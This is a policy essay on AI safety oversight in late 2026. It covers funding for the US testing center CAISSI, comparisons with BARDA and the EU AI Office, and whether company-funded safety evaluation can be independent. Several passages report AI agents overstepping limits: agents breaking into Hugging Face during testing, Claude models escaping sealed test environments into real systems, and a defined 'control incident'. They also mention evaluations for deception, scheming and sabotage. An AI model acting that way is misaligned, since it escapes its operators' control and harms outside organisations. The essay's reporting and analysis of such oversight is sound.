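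The Senate has offered less detail. On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the bill that covers NIST. The bill's summary gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists artificial intelligence among several fields the money should support, but it doesn't mention the center. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether the committee would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The clearest sign of new money for a related purpose is another Senate bill, which recommends about $2.68 billion for the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, whose work is much broader than AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes this as part of a push for more funding and protection for the agency's staff.

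Congress will probably pass another stopgap before it passes any of these bills. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said on November 30 that one "appears inevitable". Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expected it to last until February or March. On December 3, eight days before the deadline, Congress had not reached an agreement, and some Democrats were demanding limits on money for the war in Iran.

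A stopgap funding bill would keep the center near its old budget unless Congress wrote in an exception. The White House has asked for many exceptions, including $5 billion for missile defense and $2 billion for NASA's return to the moon. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists the most notable ones, and AI testing is not among them, though the full list runs to 12 pages and could include a small item for it. At last year's rate of $10 million, the center would have about $5 million to spend by March 31, halfway through the fiscal year, compared with about $14 million under the White House's request.

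Other programs were also still waiting for money at this stage, and the budget increase after Chelyabinsk took about 11 months to become law. But the first money after the anthrax letters, the tsunami and the Dallas Ebola case came within five months, and almost five months have passed since the breach. The center is also in a weak position to ask for money, because it has lost staff and, according to the Associated Press, has had no permanent head for months.

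The new Congress may be more generous. Senator Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants a stopgap into early 2027 so that the new majority can shape the rest of the year's spending, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Wiblin suggests putting proper funding for CAISSI into one of the bills that a president can hardly veto, because a veto would shut down the government. He also wants people to draft good legislation now, ready for the next shock, which matches Kingdon's advice. But authorizing $100 million a year for the center would not by itself raise its spending.

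## Why does AI safety have no agency like those for other catastrophes?

A law authorizing money for CAISI would also give the center its first legal basis of its own. Congress has ordered NASA to find dangerous asteroids and has set up BARDA to develop drugs and vaccines against biological and other threats, but it has not ordered anyone to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. Britain and the European Union have gone further, in different ways, but neither has set up anything quite like BARDA.

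### What a mission agency has

An office can have a legal duty and a budget line and still achieve very little. The established programs generally have five things:

- A duty in law, which officials can't drop without going back to the legislature. The 2005 asteroid order has outlasted several changes of president.
- A budget line, so that legislators have to change the amount openly.
- Power to buy or compel. BARDA signs contracts with drug companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, can order one to shut down.
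- In-house experts who know enough to notice when a contractor or a company is wrong.
- Someone answerable for failure, meaning a named official whom legislators can question about a task that was clearly theirs.

Accountability is often weak even in the established programs. The 2005 law gave NASA 15 years to finish its asteroid search, and NASA missed the deadline without penalty. But because the law set a deadline, Congress could ask NASA why it missed it.

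The table rates the main AI bodies as they stood in early December 2026, with BARDA for comparison.

| Body | Duty in law | Budget line | Power to buy or compel | In-house experts | Someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Yes | Yes: $1.05 billion in fiscal 2026 | Buys; can't compel | Yes | Yes: a director within the health department |
| CAISSI (US) | No | Partly: up to $10 million inside NIST's budget | Neither, beyond small research agreements | Partly: a small staff with outside partners | Weak: an acting head with another full-time job |
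| UK AISI | No | Partly: £60 million a year, which the department can move | Buys research; can't compel | Yes | Partly: the technology secretary |
| EU AI Office | Yes: the AI Act | Partly: a share of the European Commission's budget | Compels and fines; buys a little | Partly | Yes: the Commission |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | No | None announced | Neither | No: senior officials with other jobs | Partly: a chair who reports to the president |

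### CAISSI's three names and its missing director

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the president signed an executive order on AI. Congress had no part in founding it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their new models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks.

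In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, an organization that follows American innovation policy, the Commerce Department changed the center's name and adjusted its priorities. CAISI became industry's main contact in the government for testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

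The change to CAISSI in the autumn of 2026 was mostly in wording. On September 29 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats much of the 2025 text with the new term. Roll Call reported that the House science committee's bill would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

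The center's leadership has changed more than its mandate. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. According to Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, the Commerce Department gave no reason, though an official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since then.

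It is also unclear who supervises the director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays an October report by The Information, says that in the spring Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. The administration then planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to them. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If CAISI missed a dangerous capability, Congress could reasonably call Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross to testify, and each could say another was responsible.

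### Testing by agreement

CAISI's access to models depends on companies agreeing to provide it. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier ones to fit the new administration's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

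That is a lot of testing for a center with a $10 million budget, which suggests that cooperation works when companies want it to. But a company can refuse or delay access, and the center can't compel it. Under an executive order of June 2, developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model, but the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval, as MeriTalk noted.

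The Commerce Department has compulsory powers. In June it temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic during a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The department can therefore stop a company from selling a model abroad, but CAISSI, which is part of the department, has to ask companies for access to their models.

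### Britain: more capacity, no more legal power

UK AISI has no founding law either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers can change its remit without a vote in Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few months earlier, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had promised legislation to make it an arm's-length body.

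UK AISI differs from CAISI mainly in capacity. It has about eight times the budget and more than 100 technical staff. Many of them came from AI companies and universities, and they earn more than civil servants normally do. UK AISI also funds outside research, including through the Alignment Project. Like CAISI, it has access to unreleased models because companies allow it, and the two bodies have tested models together.

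A tester's skill may partly make up for its lack of legal power. Companies have a reason to cooperate with a competent tester, because it can find weaknesses before their customers or attackers do. But that reason disappears when a company expects an unwelcome result shortly before an important release, which is when the public most needs the test.

### Brussels: a regulator

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce the serious risks their models create, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

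The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

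BARDA pays companies, whereas the AI Office requires AI companies to do safety work at their own expense and checks whether they have done it. This costs taxpayers little and counters companies' tendency to underspend on safety. The Office buys some research, mainly to support its own supervision, such as technical help in judging AI risks under a contract of about €9 million. It doesn't pay for research that no single company has a duty to do, such as a general method for detecting deceptive models.

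The act's duties also mostly concern models that companies put on the European market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and a regulator in Brussels would find it harder to apply the act to a system that a company is only testing in California.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, after the White House accord with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

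Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its reported charter, it is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would be useful, but the force can only recommend it. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

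Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has said that the government won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he describes a system in which independent auditors report to company boards and officials can check compliance and take enforcement action. Someone would have to employ the people who do the checking, but the task force has no known staff of its own for that, and a president can dissolve it as easily as he created it.

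### Why the gap exists

The most obvious explanation is that the risk is new and people still disagree about it. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The risk from asteroids is much easier to agree on, because astronomers can measure the ones they find and estimate how many they have not found. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe.

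Agencies for other risks also took a long time to appear. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1992 a NASA working group recommended telescopes to search for asteroids. In 2014 NASA's inspector general complained that a single official was managing a loosely connected set of projects. NASA opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, after almost two decades of searching.

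Biodefense moved faster. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had already tried to spread anthrax, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The US government began stockpiling drugs against such attacks in 1999. Congress created BARDA in December 2006, 11 years after the Tokyo attack and five years after the anthrax letters.

By that standard AI isn't late. The US and UK institutes opened within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only three years have passed since then. This is reassuring only if the danger also develops slowly. The number of asteroids near Earth was about the same in 2016 as in 1980, so NASA's delay probably did little harm, but AI systems have changed greatly since 2023.

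Another explanation is that companies have most of the expertise and computing power. The center worked with the company Scale AI to build 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions test how much a model helps with work that could produce either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale's experts wrote and reviewed them, and the company ran about 30 models through the test. CAISI also looks for guest researchers and nonprofit partners, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Relying on companies for expertise can be awkward, as the case of Burns shows. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, but he lost the job because he had worked for one.

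But drug companies know more than the government about making vaccines, and aerospace companies know more about building telescopes. BARDA and NASA can still set conditions because they are paying customers. The government also buys AI. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. By expanding this arrangement, the government could require testing without any new law on AI developers, although a company could avoid the requirement by giving up its federal sales.

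Governments also want the AI industry to grow, which gives them a reason not to create a powerful body that might slow it down. CAISSI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The United States has combined promotion and protection before, in the Atomic Energy Commission, which encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress decided that one body should not do both and split the commission, and the safety half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

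Finally, no department is responsible for AI risk. CAISSI issued the October guidance on what to do when an AI agent escapes its controls, together with the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and a center at the National Security Agency (NSA), according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The three defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Their ten recommended practices are all voluntary. The definition is a good start for a reporting law, but none of the three has a duty to collect the reports.

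Bills in Congress would divide the work further. The House science committee's bill would keep testing at NIST, and Representative Josh Gottheimer's would put the NSA in charge of compulsory reviews. A third bill would place a board in the civilian cybersecurity agency to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Responsibility for AI is also divided within Congress, where some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report relayed by Lau and colleagues.

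Several agencies share responsibility for biodefense too, so dividing the work doesn't have to prevent it from getting done, though BARDA is clearly in charge of one part. In AI, the desire for growth and the lack of an agency clearly in charge now seem to be bigger obstacles than doubt about the risk. The science committee's unanimous vote for its CAISSI bill suggests that both parties accept the need for a testing center. They disagree much more about whether it should be able to stop a company from going ahead.

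### The case for a dedicated agency, and the case against

Supporters mainly want accountability and continuity. Representative Lori Trahan criticized the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress. ABC News quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, who hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge. With a founding law, a commerce secretary could not rewrite the center's purpose alone, and Congress could require regular reports and a permanent director. Such a law would not stop a president from removing the director or leaving the job empty. Officials removed BARDA's director, Rick Bright, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

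Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the NSA had too few staff to finish its reviews on time, developers could release models without them, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on funding it doesn't provide.

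Critics worry about capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is real because AI has a handful of rich companies and few independent experts. But CAISI, which was set up without a founding law, already has a mandate to serve as industry's point of contact. A statute that gave it a duty to the public might make capture less likely.

A more practical objection is that the government hires slowly. Its pay and security checks deter people whom AI companies would hire within weeks. The House bill would also cap the number of critical technical experts the center could recruit. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. Britain avoided many of these problems by building its institute inside a department with special pay, which suggests that flexible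 hiring rules matter more than independence.

Critics also fear that a law would lock in testing methods too early. As recently as November 24, 2026, CAISSI was asking for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). A law requiring 2026's tests would probably soon be out of date.

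Biodefense is a good example of the danger. Under the original Project BioShield, the government generally paid a company only when it delivered. In 2004 the health department gave an $877 million contract for an anthrax vaccine to VaxGen, a small company that had to cover the development costs itself. VaxGen ran into technical problems, and the department canceled the contract in December 2006. That same month Congress created BARDA, which could pay companies during development. Correcting the original design took more than two years and a second law. Still, Congress could correct it because the program already had a budget and a record of what had gone wrong.

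The asteroid law avoided the problem by setting a goal and leaving the method to NASA. An AI law could similarly give an agency the right to access models, require incident reports to a named official, and let the agency choose and revise its own tests.

Some proposals stop short of an agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run or on evaluators that companies choose. The government also runs its own tests, so "entirely" is too strong, but the public sees few of those results. A clearinghouse could start sooner than an agency and would draw on existing testers. It would still need money from Congress or a levy on companies, and it could not order a developer to give evaluators access.

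## Can safety work paid for by AI companies be independent?

AI companies do some of the work that a government agency would do if one existed. They employ safety researchers, fund outside ones and decide which evaluators may examine an unreleased model. They therefore control much of what independent research needs. Research done on these terms can be honest, and some of it has embarrassed the companies, but they have generally kept the final decision about who can examine what and how much of the evidence the public sees.

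The table sets out where a company's money or access could make a difference.

| Arrangement | Choice of question | Finding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | Managers set priorities and share out computing power | Staff depend on the company for pay and promotion, and often own its shares | The company decides what leaves the building |
| Company grant to outside researchers | The funder picks the topics, and applicants guess what it wants | Researchers may hope for another grant | Usually up to the researchers, unless the contract says otherwise |
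| Outside evaluator | The company picks the evaluator and agrees the scope | The evaluator sees what the company provides and may want another invitation | The company may delay, redact or require approval |

Selective publication can mislead readers even when nobody lies and every published report is accurate. Suppose outside teams carry out ten careful evaluations, and five find a serious problem. If the company can veto publication and blocks three of the five unfavorable reports, readers see seven reports, of which five (71%) are favorable. These numbers are invented, but medical researchers have measured this effect many times.

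### Drug trials

Clinical trials suit this kind of study because there are thousands of them, many have similar designs, and researchers usually declare who paid for them. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the best-known summary in 2017. In it, Andreas Lundh and his colleagues combined 75 studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Those studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

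The review reports risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common in the sponsored group. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is.

- Sponsored studies were more likely to find that the treatment worked: 1.27 (1.19 to 1.37).
- They were also more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion: 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51).
- Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often: 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).
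- On harmful side effects the estimate was too imprecise to tell: 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93).

So if 60 of every 100 independent studies favored a treatment, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored trials did about as well on most standard measures of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The difference must have other causes, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative, leaving bad results unpublished or writing a generous conclusion. Part of it may be innocent, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail.

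A smaller study of research reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight shows why checking methods isn't enough. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports favorable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry and in one of the 23 with no industry sponsor. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of that gap reliably. But they scored about the same as the others on a standard checklist for bias, so checking their methods would not have warned a reader.

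Research seems to be a little more independent when industry shares the cost with another funder. Of 409 industry-sponsored clinical trials that were among the most cited of 2019 to 2022, 92% of those funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding (*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*).

Animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, show the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies without industry funding reported larger benefits from the drugs. The industry-sponsored studies still drew favorable conclusions somewhat more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although that difference could be chance. One plausible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay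 for human trials wants to know how well its drug works, while a company already selling a drug wants a good result to show to doctors.

If that is right, an AI company's money should distort internal tests less than published ones, because the company needs to know what its model will do. But the comparison with medicine is limited. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cautions that less is known about how industry money affects basic science, which resembles most AI safety research more closely than clinical trials do. AI evaluations are also too few and too varied to pool the way Lundh and his colleagues pooled drug studies.

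### Tobacco and the Grey Hoodie Project

Critics of company funding often cite the tobacco industry's research council. In January 1954, soon after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of respected scientists chose most of its grants, which totaled hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. But much of the money funded research on the general biology of disease instead of on whether cigarettes caused it, and the industry's lawyers helped select a separate set of "special projects". The council let the industry keep saying that more research was needed. It closed after the companies' 1998 settlement with the US states.

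When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers the council had funded, more than 90% said that smoking caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The council could misinform the public while paying honest people because it influenced which questions they worked on.

Authors with ties to the tobacco industry did reach different conclusions from other authors on a question that directly threatened the industry. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on secondhand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had industry ties, 29 concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

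Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that large technology companies use similar methods, and that funding universities gives these companies a responsible public image, some influence over events and decisions there, a say in what individual scientists study, and a way to find academics receptive to their views. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding the two researchers could trace had received money from such companies.

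The comparison has weaknesses. Counting who took money doesn't show whether the money changed any results, which the Cochrane review and the secondhand smoke study did measure. Computer scientists have also worked with companies for decades on subjects unrelated to harm, so a grant from Google may have paid for research on faster databases. And cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas the worst dangers of AI are uncertain and AI products are useful.

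AI companies also warn the public about their own technology, which tobacco companies avoided doing for decades. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. This makes the comparison with tobacco imperfect, but a company can warn sincerely about future AI and still prefer not to hear that the model it is about to sell is unsafe. The tobacco case is most useful as a warning about bias in the choice of research questions, where it is hardest to see.

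### In-house safety teams

Safety staff at AI companies do publish results that hurt their employers. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and released the results. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude in these tests, a finding Anthropic had no commercial reason to advertise. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organizations' real systems.

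What a company publishes can still differ from what it knows. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not clearly false, but it left out most of this uncertainty, which the public learned about only because an outsider had seen both versions.

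A safety team's freedom to choose its questions also depends on resources that managers control. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

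Departing staff may also have a financial reason not to criticize their employer. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

The most serious recent dispute concerns contact with outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't check either version. Even without knowing who is right, staff may become more cautious about talking to evaluators.

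Many employees do speak publicly about AI risk. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier companies, has 1,134 entries in the list of signatories copied by akrolsmir (2026), including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Nearly a quarter (267) signed anonymously, though people can have reasons other than fear for withholding their names.

### Company grants and the AI Safety Fund

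Outside researchers who receive company grants keep a separate employer and usually the right to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is a useful test of how well such grants work, because four rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set it up together, with some money from philanthropists.

The fund's design dealt with several of the problems above. No single company chose the grantees. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the money, and an advisory committee included outside experts as well as company staff. It was harder to remove the interests that the companies shared, as the tobacco companies also did when they jointly funded their council. The fund also lost its outside administrator when the Meridian Institute closed and the Forum took over management in 2025.

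The grants don't look like an effort to avoid awkward subjects. Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that, if they work, could expose failures in the funders' own products. There is also no public sign that the companies suppressed a grantee's results.

The fund's main failure was that it was too small. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, the fund's starting money would pay for about five hours of the company's computing. The latest grants averaged roughly half a million dollars each, and the fund now seems to be winding down, while OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously. A company that wanted to steer the field's research through this fund would have had very little money to do it with. Voluntary grants of this kind can be fairly independent but still too small and unreliable.

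### Evaluators who take no fee

METR has gone further than most groups to avoid company money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction, and takes no payment for its risk assessments. It had still raised about $71 million in commitments within six months by August 2026.

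METR does accept free tokens from the companies it assesses, and describes the amount as significant. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR would also struggle to replace its access to the companies' unreleased models at any price, because nobody else can sell that access.

Apollo Research sets a different limit on the funding it accepts. Its grant from the AI Safety Fund came partly from companies whose models it tests. In July 2026, for example, it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. The grant doesn't show that Apollo went easy on any company, but it is relevant when judging Apollo's findings.

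Some critics think money is a minor part of the problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they matter less when an evaluator publishes its evidence for others to check.

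METR's largest recent assessment is a good example of what an evaluator that charges no fees can and can't do. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data, interviews and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

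Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could make the same one, and readers couldn't tell which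 kind of company they were dealing with.

The headline finding is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Anthropic went public two weeks later and investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a better test. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The review included this finding even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

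### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Under the pledges, evaluators would go from testing finished models to watching how companies build them.

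In difficult negotiations over the terms, both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The table compares the two arrangements with the clearest published terms.

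| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though Apollo can ask for others |
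| Redactions | Only in narrow categories, and METR can challenge them publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Findings from conversations | No separate rule announced | OpenAI must formally confirm them, or Apollo must establish them independently |

The rule in the last row limits what Apollo can publish from insiders. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week, and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also weakens the kind of evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

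Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

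Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

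Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. It seems fair to conclude, as he does, that the program as a whole doesn't meet Altman's pledge but is still good news, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

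Anthropic's program is stronger, but only METR has the full terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons. Accenture, a consulting firm, is even less independent. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

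Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it may technically meet that rule, but it still has a valuable partnership with Anthropic to protect.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas both AI companies picked their own reviewers and made their promises voluntarily. Staffing is another limit. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

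### The case for company money

Some of the most important evidence exists only inside the companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an outsider who studied only released products would have learned nothing about it until afterwards. Access to Anthropic's unreleased models also raised METR's estimate of the speedup above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported alongside an earlier model.

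Computing power is another reason to do safety research inside AI companies. Research on the largest models is very expensive for a university but fairly cheap for a company that already has the machines. In-house researchers can also change the model when they find a problem, while an outside report improves safety only if the company acts on it.

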